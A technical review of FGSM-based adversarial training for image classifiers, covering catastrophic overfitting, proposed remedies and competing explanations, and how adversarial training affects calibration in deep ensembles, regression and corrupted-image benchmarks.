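In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at a radius of 8/255. Accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data. All three runs collapsed at around the twentieth pass. Pan also saved the weights every 100 batches, and these checkpoints show what changed during the collapse.

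| Measure | Last checkpoint before collapse | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy against ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD direction | 0.82 | 0.00 |

By the second checkpoint, the training attack's perturbations were unrelated in direction to those PGD found. Accuracy against FGSM rose, and accuracy against three-step PGD rose to 86%. Even a multi-step attack can therefore fail to reveal the collapse if it takes too few steps.

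Images lost their robustness at different times. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and those that failed early tended to start with small margins. Images failed in a similar order in a separately trained network (rank correlation 0.48).

The change is even more misleading at larger radii. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a network's best checkpoint with its final one at a radius of 16/255. Clean accuracy rose from 54.7% to 80.8% and FGSM accuracy from 34.3% to 76.6%, so anyone who tested only on clean images and FGSM would choose the final network, even though its accuracy against ten-step PGD had fallen from 26.0% to zero.

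A warning sign appears in the input gradients shortly before the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient where the attack starts with the gradient where it ends. This takes almost no extra computation, because the backward pass that updates the weights can also supply the second gradient. In one run, the two gradients began to point in different directions about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

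### Random starts and the cost of training

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this collapse "catastrophic overfitting" and showed that a small change to FGSM could prevent it on CIFAR-10. They first moved each pixel by a random amount between −epsilon and epsilon, then took the signed step and clipped the total perturbation to the allowed radius. They tested the model against 50-step PGD with ten random restarts and a radius of 8/255.

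| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image, step 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Training fails with a step of 16/255 because of clipping. The step is twice the radius, so it moves every pixel to the boundary or past it, wherever the pixel started. After clipping, every change is exactly 8/255 up or down, and the random start no longer varies its size. With a step of 8/255, about half the pixels stop short of the boundary.

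Wong and colleagues concluded that training examples need to cover the whole allowed region. As evidence, they found that PGD perturbations against a collapsed network tended to lie further inside the region than those against a robust one. Tramèr and colleagues had also used a random start, but with a narrower range and half the step size. When Wong and colleagues repeated that method on MNIST with ten seeds, robust accuracy averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points. Their own version averaged 86.2% and varied by less than one point.

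They also checked that the robustness was genuine by using exact optimization, which can prove for small MNIST networks that no change to an image within a given radius causes a mistake. At a radius of 0.1, this method certified 96.8% of test images for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. The calculation was too large to run for CIFAR-10.

FGSM training reached 45% PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in 6 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and 43% on ImageNet at 2/255 in 12 hours on four cards. The original PGD training code took about 83 hours on CIFAR-10 on the same hardware. Most of that difference came from lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which let Wong and colleagues train for far fewer passes. With the same two changes, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the one-step attack itself made training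 about 2.8 times faster.

### Other remedies

A random start does not always prevent the collapse. Zhao and colleagues' network was trained with one at a perturbation size of 16/255 and still collapsed. Later methods try to keep the loss close to linear around each input, vary the attack more, or penalize the examples on which the attack fails.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient alignment (GradAlign, 2020) penalizes a network when its input gradients have different directions at different points within the radius. The penalty would be large in the invented example, where the slope is 0.4 at the image and −0.4 at the end of the FGSM step. If the gradient keeps its direction, one step is as good as several. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) show in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* that, for l2 attacks, the one-step perturbation already satisfies the condition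 for the best one when the gradient has the same direction at both ends of the step. GradAlign requires extra computation, and in Zhao and colleagues' tests at 16/255 it failed in all three runs.

N-FGSM, the method from *Make Some Noise*, uses stronger noise and does not clip the resulting perturbation. Clipping makes the change exactly the same size in many pixels. Without it, the sizes vary and some exceed epsilon, so the network can't rely on a few fixed distances. N-FGSM adds almost no computation to FGSM training.

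Another approach targets training examples on which the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, calls these abnormal adversarial examples. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. Lin's method breaks this cycle by adding a penalty that discourages the network from producing them.

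Teymourian and colleagues instead shorten the step when the loss curves. Suppose a trial step of length a reduces the slope to a fraction r of its initial value. If the loss is quadratic, its peak is at a distance of

$$\frac{a}{1-r}$$

In the invented example, the slope falls by half after a step of 2/255, so the formula gives 4/255, which is where the loss peaks. The paper's method, SORA, estimates r from earlier batches to avoid extra computation and replaces a with a fixed constant. It then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and the resulting limit.

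They tested it on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The figures are accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Training method | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 1.9% | 15.5% |
| Abnormal-example penalty | 1.9% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 35.5% | 18.6% |

Teymourian and colleagues ran each older method with the best settings from earlier work, and they found no settings that worked well on both PathMNIST and the usual datasets. A remedy that works on CIFAR-10 may therefore fail on a different kind of image.

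### Three explanations and their evidence

**Gradient concentration.** Mehouachi and Jabari attribute the collapse to gradients that depend on only a few pixels. They measure this with a participation ratio, which gives the effective number of pixels that contribute to the gradient g:

$$\text{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\lVert g\rVert_1}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\right)^2$$

The ratio is 2.1 for the earlier three-pixel gradient, (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), but only 1.1 for (0.5, −0.01, 0.01). FGSM still changes all three pixels by the same magnitude in the second case, even though two of them hardly affect the loss. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and FGM perturbations falls from 0.84 for the first gradient to 0.60 for the second.

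In experiments on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio dropped sharply as collapse set in. Among networks trained with norms between l2 and l-infinity, those with norms close to l-infinity were more robust until training collapsed, while those with norms closer to l2 were stable but less robust. Choosing the norm for each image according to its gradient prevented collapse, even over 200 passes through the training data.

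This supports a link with concentration, but the perturbations also differ in size. With epsilon fixed at 8/255, a CIFAR-10 perturbation has an l2 length of up to 1.74 under the l-infinity norm but only 0.03 under l2. Moving towards l2 therefore changes the attack's shape and also weakens it, and either change could prevent the collapse. The drop in participation ratio could also be a result of the collapse.

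A backdoored network gives a chosen answer whenever its input contains a pattern called a trigger. Zhao and colleagues propose that FGSM perturbations act as weak triggers for the correct class, much as label leaking would suggest. To test this, they penalized perturbations for resembling the running average for their class. At a perturbation size of 16/255, this raised the final accuracy against ten-step PGD from zero to 34.0%. The penalty as printed compares the signs of gradients, which have zero derivative almost everywhere, so the experiment must have used a smoother version. The penalty also makes perturbations more varied, which could improve robustness even if they contained no trigger.

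Other tests used repairs developed for backdoored networks. After a collapse, one pass of training on clean images removed the failure, but it tended to return. Collapsed networks also contained weights far larger than their layer's average. Penalizing these outliers prevented collapse in all three runs, while an ordinary l2 penalty on all weights did not. This is good evidence that the outliers help cause the failure. The evidence for a trigger is weaker, because the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely after collapse. Zhao and colleagues interpret this overlap to mean that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation.

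Pan attributes the collapse to weight drift. Pan kept a running average of each network's recent weights, and this average stayed robust while the network itself collapsed. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but accuracy against ten-step PGD fell by between 69% and 77% in relative terms. Because the training loss changes so little, minimizing it does not push the weights back.

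The experiment explains why a collapsed network stays collapsed better than it explains why the network collapses in the first place. Averaged weights often have a lower loss than the individual weights that go into them, so the starting point of the line may already have had an advantage, and a network could still have lowered its own training loss by collapsing. Pan also suggests that random noise in training carries the weights away, but acknowledges that plain FGSM training keeps pushing them in one direction. The running average of the weights eventually drifts too, and resetting the network to that average does not rescue it.

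These explanations mostly describe the same event at different levels. Concentration is a property of the input gradient, a trigger is something the network has learned from the perturbations, and drift is a change in the weights. Large outlier weights, for example, could both make the network respond to a weak pattern and concentrate its gradient on a few pixels.

Pan and Lin disagree about what starts the collapse. Pan attributes it to random drift, which can happen without any incentive in training, whereas Lin argues that each ineffective attack trains the network to make the next one less effective. The persistent push toward collapse in plain FGSM training fits Lin's account better. Tracking the participation ratio, the outlier weights and the number of abnormal examples batch by batch in a single run would show which changes first.

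### Current robust accuracy

Pan compares one-step methods using scores from a 2026 benchmark that Pan co-wrote. The scores are AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for 18-layer networks. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
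| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| LIET (2025) | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

Plain FGSM does better here than in earlier tests because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on validation images, usually from before the collapse, so its score doesn't mean that training was stable. The best one-step methods match multi-step PGD with averaged weights, which is the fairer comparison because averaging adds six points on CIFAR-10. An extended version of Mehouachi and Jabari's method, with a noisy start and an added consistency term, reached 49.6% on CIFAR-10 in the same benchmark.

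Pan's method penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and resets the weights to their running average if PGD accuracy drops by more than eight points. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, while none collapsed with it, and only one needed it. Pan calculates that zero collapses in four runs is still compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The timing of the reset also mattered. In one run, the eight-point threshold gave a final accuracy of 50.6%, while a ten-point threshold triggered the reset one pass later and gave 7.9%.

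One-step training is no longer dramatically faster. Pan's method took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the fastest strong one-step methods and about two hours for PGD training.

### Why small radii largely escape

FGSM fails only if the loss rises and falls again within the length of the step. A quadratic loss that starts with slope s and returns to its initial value at distance epsilon has a downward curvature of 2s/epsilon. For the same initial slope, dividing epsilon by four quadruples the required curvature. FGSM is therefore more likely to remain an effective attack throughout training when epsilon is small.

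Mehouachi and Jabari's ImageNet results show this dependence on radius. They started each network from pretrained weights, trained it adversarially for 15 passes, and tested it with 50-step PGD at the training radius.

| Training method | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.2% | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| FGSM with a random start | 36.9% | 25.1% | 16.5% |
| N-FGSM | 38.1% | 26.3% | 17.1% |
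| Adaptive norm | 37.9% | 28.4% | 19.8% |

Plain FGSM did as well as any of the remedies at 2/255. The small perturbations Kireev and colleagues used in their tests on corrupted images should carry a similarly low risk of failure. But no radius is safe for every dataset. For example, N-FGSM failed on PathMNIST at 8/255.

### Confidence during the collapse

Lin plots how prediction confidence changes for normal and abnormal examples during a collapse at a perturbation size of 16/255, but the plot doesn't give the calibration error. Accuracy alone gives a lower limit on that error for Zhao and colleagues' final network, which classified no images correctly under ten-step PGD. Its expected calibration error on the attacked images therefore equals its average confidence, which is at least 10% with ten classes and probably much higher.

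The collapse could improve or worsen calibration on clean images, because accuracy rises and confidence may rise by more or less than accuracy. Pan's networks would be a poor test of this because they were trained with strong label smoothing, which directly reduces confidence by setting the correct answer's target probability below 1.

The theory suggests that a collapsed network loses the softer probabilities that adversarial training is supposed to produce. In the two-class example, the attack produced them by moving the classes closer together. Once FGSM stops raising the loss, training is close to ordinary training on slightly altered images. A calibration result for an FGSM-trained network is therefore weak evidence about adversarial training unless the network also stays accurate under PGD with enough steps to reveal a collapse.

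## Controlled experiments in deep ensembles and regression

As far as they knew, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues were the first to test whether FGSM training improves a network's uncertainty estimates. Their 2016 experiments changed each input by 1% of its range, or 2.55/255 for an image. Goodfellow and colleagues' radius on MNIST was 25 times larger. Catastrophic overfitting is unlikely at such a small radius, although nobody checked these networks against PGD.

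### The recipe

The method, now known as a deep ensemble, has three parts:

1. Train each network with a proper scoring rule as its loss. Cross-entropy already qualifies, so an ordinary classifier needs no change.
2. Add FGSM training, with clean and adversarial examples weighted equally.
3. Train five networks from different random starting weights, with the data in different orders, and average their predicted probabilities.

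The published pseudocode marks the FGSM step as optional. The step's epsilon is set separately for each input feature because the features in a regression problem can have very different units. A change of 0.25 might be trivial for a temperature but very large for a concentration.

Every network trains on the whole dataset. Lakshminarayanan's group also tried bagging, which gives each network its own random resample of the data, but this made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

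Averaging predictions lowers confidence where the networks disagree. If one network gives an image a 0.99 probability of being a 3 and another gives it a 0.99 probability of being an 8, the average is about 0.5 for each. Averaging and the FGSM step can both reduce overconfidence, so it is hard to tell what the FGSM step contributes.

### Separating the adversarial step from the rest

To isolate the effect of the FGSM step, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared networks trained with and without it at each ensemble size. They also trained a third version in which the signs of the perturbation were random.

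The random perturbation changes every pixel by the same amount as FGSM does, so the two have the same size under any norm and differ only in direction. Training with either one also uses twice as many examples as ordinary training. If FGSM does better than random signs, the extra examples alone can't be the reason.

For a small epsilon, FGSM raises the average loss in proportion to epsilon. The effects of random sign perturbations mostly cancel, so they change the average loss only by a term proportional to epsilon squared and the curvature of the loss.

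The design lacks a control for temperature. In the two-class example, a higher temperature could do everything that adversarial training did. Comparing the networks after temperature scaling would have tested whether the same is true here.

### Digits, house numbers and ImageNet

On MNIST, the networks had three hidden layers of 200 units. FGSM training improved accuracy, NLL and the Brier score at every ensemble size, and it did better than training with random-sign perturbations. The pattern was similar for a network with two hidden layers and for a convolutional network.

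This is good evidence that the direction of the perturbation matters, but weaker evidence about calibration, because accuracy also improved and both scores reward accuracy. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe the estimates as well calibrated but did not report a calibration error for their classifiers.

On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, FGSM training helped a single convolutional network slightly, and the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. The researchers suggest that adversarial training might not move the decision boundary much when the classes are well separated, but they don't know whether that applies here. The MNIST result makes this explanation doubtful, because those digits are also well separated and the benefit did not disappear. Averaging the networks' predictions may also have already removed most of the overconfidence that FGSM training would have removed.

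For ImageNet, they had only enough computing power to test the effect of ensemble size, so the results say nothing about adversarial training:

| Networks | Error | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

FGSM training roughly doubles the computation for each update, so training five networks with it takes about as much computation as training ten ordinary ones. The ImageNet figures above suggest that it would have to lower the NLL of a five-network ensemble by more than 0.02 to beat training five more ordinary networks, although the ten-network ensemble would need twice as much computation for each prediction.

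### Predicting numbers instead of classes

In regression, the network predicts a number, such as a house price. Each network in the ensemble has two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ², which describe a normal distribution over the possible answers. The loss for a true value y is

$$\frac{\ln \sigma^2(x)}{2}+\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}+\text{constant}$$

A small variance gives a low loss if the prediction is accurate and a very high one if it is not. The NLL can be negative because it is computed from a probability density, which can exceed 1.

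The ensemble's mean is the average of its members' means. Its variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means. If two networks predict 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble predicts 12 with a variance of 5.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested small networks with one hidden layer on a standard set of regression problems, using 20 train-test splits for most of them. The table shows the NLL (lower is better) for seven of these problems, with the published error bars.

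| Dataset | One network | One network with FGSM training | Five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.55 ± 0.36 | 2.57 ± 0.37 | 2.41 ± 0.25 |
| Concrete strength | 3.22 ± 0.31 | 3.21 ± 0.26 | 3.06 ± 0.18 |
| Energy | 1.61 ± 0.40 | 1.51 ± 0.28 | 1.38 ± 0.22 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | −1.11 ± 0.04 | −1.12 ± 0.04 | −1.20 ± 0.02 |
| Naval propulsion | −5.65 ± 0.28 | −4.08 ± 0.13 | −5.63 ± 0.26 |
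| Power plant | 2.82 ± 0.04 | 2.82 ± 0.04 | 2.79 ± 0.04 |
| Protein | 2.87 ± 0.03 | 2.91 ± 0.03 | 2.83 ± 0.02 |

FGSM training made little difference on six of the seven datasets but clearly did harm on the naval dataset. The NLL there rose by 1.57, so the typical probability density assigned to the true value fell by a factor of about 4.8. The paper concludes that adversarial training does not significantly help on these benchmarks, which is accurate but leaves out the naval result. Using five networks improved the NLL on the other six datasets, though often by less than the error bars.

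Learning the variance mattered far more than either of the other parts. When five networks were trained to predict only the mean, and the spread of their predictions was used as the uncertainty estimate, the NLL on Boston housing was 17.28. On a dataset of song release years, 80% prediction intervals built this way contained only 20% of the true values.

### When adversarial training widens the error bars too much

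A simple calculation, again not a published result, shows how FGSM training could cause harm like that seen on the naval data. Suppose the target is a linear function of one input, with slope w, plus normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. Suppose also that the network has learned the line and only has to fit its predicted standard deviation, s.

The attack always moves the prediction away from the true value, so it increases every error by ε|w|. Training on equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs then gives

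$$s^2=\sigma^2+\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\epsilon|w|\,\sigma+\tfrac12\,\epsilon^2w^2$$

When ε|w| = 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the network predicts a standard deviation of 0.104, which is only 4% too wide and hardly affects the NLL on clean data. If the noise is 0.002, the network predicts 0.0084, which is about four times too wide, and its NLL on clean data is 0.96 worse. A 1% change to the input is therefore harmless when the data are noisy, but it can dominate the uncertainty estimate when the target is almost exactly predictable.

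The naval data may be a case of this kind, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did not investigate the cause. They left out the results for five networks with FGSM training because these were very similar to those for five ordinary networks. That similarity would be surprising for the naval data if excessive variance was the problem, because an ensemble's variance is never smaller than the average variance of its members, so averaging could not have narrowed the error bars.

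### Letters shown to a network that knows only digits

The test closest to distribution shift used images from classes that the networks had never seen. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits and showed them letters from notMNIST, a dataset of images of the same size. They measured the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

With ten classes, entropy runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 2.30, when every class has a probability of 0.1. If a network gives one digit a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly, its prediction has an entropy of 0.54. If five such networks each favour a different digit, their average prediction has an entropy of 1.82.

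Entropy on the letters rose as the ensemble grew, and its most common value rose slightly faster with FGSM training than without it. Entropy on the digits stayed low. The researchers take the faster rise as a sign that adversarial training helps with unknown classes, though the difference was small compared with the effect of adding networks.

Higher entropy on letters is desirable, but it doesn't measure calibration, because a digit classifier is never right about a letter. A model that gives all ten digits equal probability for every image would get the best possible score on this test. Raising the temperature increases entropy on the letters, but also on the digits. High entropy also isn't the right response to every letter, since the networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

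Another experiment mixed digits with letters and measured accuracy only on images for which confidence exceeded a threshold. This form of selective classification is closer to what a user needs. Deep ensembles did much better on it than Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which keeps dropout on at test time and averages many predictions from one network.

The accuracy in such a test depends on the mix of images. Suppose a network's confidence exceeds the threshold on 95% of digits and 20% of letters, and the network classifies 99% of those accepted digits correctly. Its accuracy on the accepted images is 82% if half of the test images are letters, but 97% if only a tenth are. The test can rank models on the same mix, but a threshold chosen on one mix doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on another.

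### Air-quality forecasts

In *Probabilistic Deep Learning to Quantify Uncertainty in Air Quality Forecasting*, Murad, Kraemer and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to a practical regression problem. They forecast levels of two sizes of airborne particle, PM2.5 and PM10, up to 24 hours ahead at four monitoring stations in Trondheim, Norway. They trained the models on data from 2019 and made forecasts for January 2020. In a separate classification task, they predicted whether the particle level would exceed a threshold.

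In a study of air pollution prediction, researchers used "free" adversarial training, which creates perturbations from the gradients already computed for weight updates and so adds almost no computation. They report that it improved NLL in regression and cross-entropy in classification, with negligible effects on the other measures. Larger perturbations could reduce accuracy. The improvement was greater for particle levels than for threshold warnings. Smoother probabilities do not help a model detect rare events, and the researchers attribute the difference to the rarity of high pollution.

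The scores below are averages over the four stations and two particle sizes, calculated from the published results. Errors and interval widths are in micrograms per cubic metre. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a distribution to the weights the network passed through in training, then draws weights from it to make many predictions.

| Model | NLL | Root mean square error | Values inside the predicted interval | Interval width |
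|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian neural network | 1.29 | 5.28 | 93% | 19.8 |
| SWAG with adversarial training | 1.82 | 5.72 | 77% | 13.8 |
| Deep ensemble, ten networks | 2.18 | 5.57 | 70% | 10.6 |
| MC dropout | 2.51 | 5.66 | 67% | 9.9 |

The intervals were apparently meant to contain 95% of the values, so every model except the Bayesian network was clearly overconfident. SWAG had a better NLL than the deep ensemble despite slightly larger errors, as one would expect if adversarial training had widened its intervals. But only the SWAG results are labeled "with adversarial training", and the models differ in other ways, so the table can't show what caused the difference.

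Murad and colleagues do directly compare models with and without adversarial training, using MC dropout and a deep ensemble as examples. Their plots show fewer overconfident predictions with adversarial training. This fits the calculation above, because wider error bars help when the originals are too narrow.

Multiplying the deep ensemble's standard deviations by a constant might have worked as well as adversarial training. If the forecast errors were normally distributed, a factor of about 1.9 would raise the ensemble's coverage from 70% to 95%. *CLEAR* (2025), which introduces a method for calibrating prediction intervals, notes that such rescaling is already common in applied work. The air-quality study did not compare adversarial training with rescaling. It also did not test severe shift, and it leaves seasonal and out-of-domain changes to future work.

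### Why most deep ensembles leave the step out

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues concluded that ensembles improved uncertainty estimates in every case. They found that adversarial training helped on some datasets and measures but was "not strictly necessary in all cases".

Later work mostly kept the ensemble and dropped adversarial training. *CLEAR* notes that many practitioners now say "deep ensembles" without implying adversarial training, and that the original regression results do not suggest much benefit from it. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes the common practice as training identically configured networks that differ only in their starting weights and the order of the data. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) likewise uses a deep ensemble of five 18-layer networks with different random seeds.

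Computational demands probably contributed to this change. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) points out that training or running several large pretrained models can already require a prohibitive amount of computation. An FGSM step would add more computation during training and a perturbation radius to tune.

The success of deep ensembles under distribution shift is therefore not evidence for adversarial training. The benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues compares whole methods, so it does not estimate what an FGSM step would add to an ensemble. In *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained networks to disagree more across all possible inputs, which improved both predictions and calibration on out-of-distribution regression data. They also explored variants that use adversarial training, but the main method does not depend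 on it.

No ablation from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the FGSM step in a deep ensemble. Recent ablations examine other components. For example, *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) tests the effects of averaging five networks, adding a block to the architecture, and rescaling the logits after training.

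## Controlled experiments on corrupted images

In 2021, Kireev and colleagues measured how the FGSM step affects calibration error on corrupted images. The ensemble experiments had isolated that step but had not measured this effect. The 2021 study is still the most direct test of whether one-step adversarial training improves calibration under distribution shift.

### How the experiment worked

The experiments used 18-layer ResNets trained from random weights on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. The adversarially trained networks were trained only on attacked images, made with FGSM for l-infinity radii and FGM for l2 radii. The learning rate, batch size and number of epochs were the same as for the ordinary networks. The test data were CIFAR-10-C and the matching 100 classes of ImageNet-C, and all scores are averages over 15 corruptions at five severities.

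Kireev's group searched over the training radius, whereas earlier researchers had mostly tested published robust networks, keeping the radius each had been trained with. On CIFAR-10, the group tried l-infinity radii from 0.1/255 to 16/255 and l2 radii from 0.01 to 1.

FGSM training can collapse at large radii, so the experiments used ten-step PGD instead at radii of 8/255 and 10/255. Under an attack with 100 gradient steps and five random restarts, the l2-trained CIFAR-10 network was far more robust than the ordinary network, so catastrophic overfitting can't explain its results.

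They augmented the training images only with flips and crops, because many other edits resemble the test corruptions. But they chose each radius by its accuracy on the test corruptions, which could inflate the adversarially trained networks' results. As a check, they repeated the selection with four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). The chosen radius changed only for l-infinity training on ImageNet-100, where test accuracy stayed the same. The extra corruptions come from the same families as the 15 test corruptions, so the check provides little evidence about other kinds of shift.

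### Results on CIFAR-10-C

The best l-infinity radius was 1/255, an eighth of the usual one, and the best l2 radius was 0.1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted ECE | Corrupted ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 2.9% | 16.6% | 11.3% |
| FGSM, radius 1/255 | 93.3% | 82.7% | 3.9% | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| FGM, radius 0.1 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 3.7% | 10.5% | 5.8% |

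Both kinds of training made calibration slightly worse on clean images and much better on corrupted ones. Accuracy rose most on the most severely corrupted images. FGSM training added 3 points at the mildest severity (87.6% to 90.8%) and 13 at the harshest (57.9% to 71.2%). A wider, 28-layer network gained about as much on average, from 75.6% to 84.8% with FGSM and 85.5% with FGM, but Kireev and colleagues don't report its calibration error.

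The last column matters most for calibration. Each temperature was the value that gave the lowest ECE on clean images, and it was then applied to the corrupted ones. (An appendix table gives 6.5% instead of 6.7% for FGSM.) About five points of the benefit of adversarial training remain after temperature scaling, which removed all of it in the earlier example of two overlapping classes.

These figures average mild and severe damage together, and *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that such corrections work well mainly at the two mildest severities.

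### More correct answers, about the same confidence

A network's ECE can fall because the network becomes less confident or because it is right more often. Kireev and colleagues don't report average confidence, but their figures allow an estimate. The estimate below is original to this report.

In an overconfident bin, average confidence equals accuracy plus the gap. If every bin is overconfident, the average confidence over all images is therefore accuracy plus ECE. Underconfident bins lower it:

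$$\text{average confidence} = \text{accuracy} + \text{ECE} - 2U$$

Here U is the part of the ECE that comes from underconfident bins. It is probably small, because all the CIFAR-10 networks needed temperatures above 1, mostly between 1.2 and 1.5, even on clean images. Setting U to zero gives these estimates:

| Training | Estimated confidence, clean | Estimated confidence, corrupted | Fall in confidence | Fall in accuracy |
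|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 91.2% | 6.8 | 20.5 |
| FGSM, radius 1/255 | 97.2% | 93.5% | 3.7 | 10.6 |
| FGM, radius 0.1 | 97.3% | 93.9% | 3.4 | 10.2 |

On corrupted images, the FGSM-trained network is apparently about two points more confident than the ordinary one. Its accuracy is eight points higher, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy is about six points smaller. Underconfident bins would have to contribute at least 1.15 points more to its ECE than to the ordinary network's for its confidence to be no higher. That is possible, but at 1.15 points the two networks would be equally confident, and the gain in calibration would still come from accuracy.

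The table also suggests that adversarial training did not make the network's confidence more sensitive to drops in accuracy. In all three rows, corrupting the images lowers confidence by about a third as much as it lowers accuracy, but the adversarially trained networks have less accuracy to lose.

The main CIFAR-10 comparison by Kireev and colleagues covers 13 alternatives to ordinary training, including noise and image-editing methods unrelated to adversarial examples. Their accuracy on corrupted images ranges from 80.5% to 89.6%, but the sum of accuracy and ECE ranges only from 92.6% to 95.1%. The differences in ECE between these methods therefore mostly reflect differences in accuracy.

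Training at 8/255 works differently. Accuracy on corrupted images was 73.8%, slightly below the ordinary network's, but ECE was even lower than at 1/255. Average confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE, so this network's was below 84.6%. It is better calibrated than the ordinary network because it is less confident, a pattern that recurs in other networks trained at large radii. Judged by ECE alone, the 8/255 network is better than the 1/255 one, although it makes about 50% more mistakes.

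The downward trend in ECE also remained after temperature scaling. One likely reason is that training at a large radius lowers accuracy on clean images too, so accuracy drops less from clean to corrupted images and a temperature fitted on clean images transfers better.

### Results on ImageNet-100-C

On larger photographs, there was much less to gain.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE | Corrupted ECE after temperature scaling |
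|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6% | 47.5% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| FGSM | 86.5% | 47.7% | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| FGM | 86.3% | 48.4% | 9.4% | 6.5% |

FGSM training left accuracy almost unchanged and made calibration worse before and after scaling. FGM training improved ECE by 0.6 points, but this advantage disappeared after scaling. Kireev and colleagues say adversarial training improves calibration on both datasets, but their FGSM results on ImageNet-100 contradict this.

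The FGM result fits the estimate from CIFAR-10, since a method that hardly changes accuracy should hardly change ECE. That estimate doesn't fully explain the FGSM result. Accuracy plus ECE rises from 57.5% to 60.1%, so the network probably became more confident without becoming more accurate. The paper doesn't explain why this happened under one norm and not the other. Differences this small may also be partly due to chance. Kireev's group repeated only one method with different random seeds, one of their own on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

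On a set of naturally difficult photographs, the ordinary network reached 5.9% accuracy, compared with 5.0% for FGSM training and 5.5% for FGM training. On paintings, sculptures and other renditions, all three scored 33.2%. Adversarial training with a perturbation radius chosen for blur and noise therefore did not improve accuracy on either set.

### Gains on noise, losses on fog and contrast

Results differ greatly between corruptions, which the averages do not show. The table gives CIFAR-10-C accuracy for FGM training at different l2 radii, where a radius of 0 means ordinary training.

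| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 76.0% | 83.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 72.9% | 77.2% | 81.6% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 89.9% | 90.2% | 89.9% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 84.4% | 87.5% | 86.9% | 85.7% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
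| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 65.9% | 63.5% | 59.3% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
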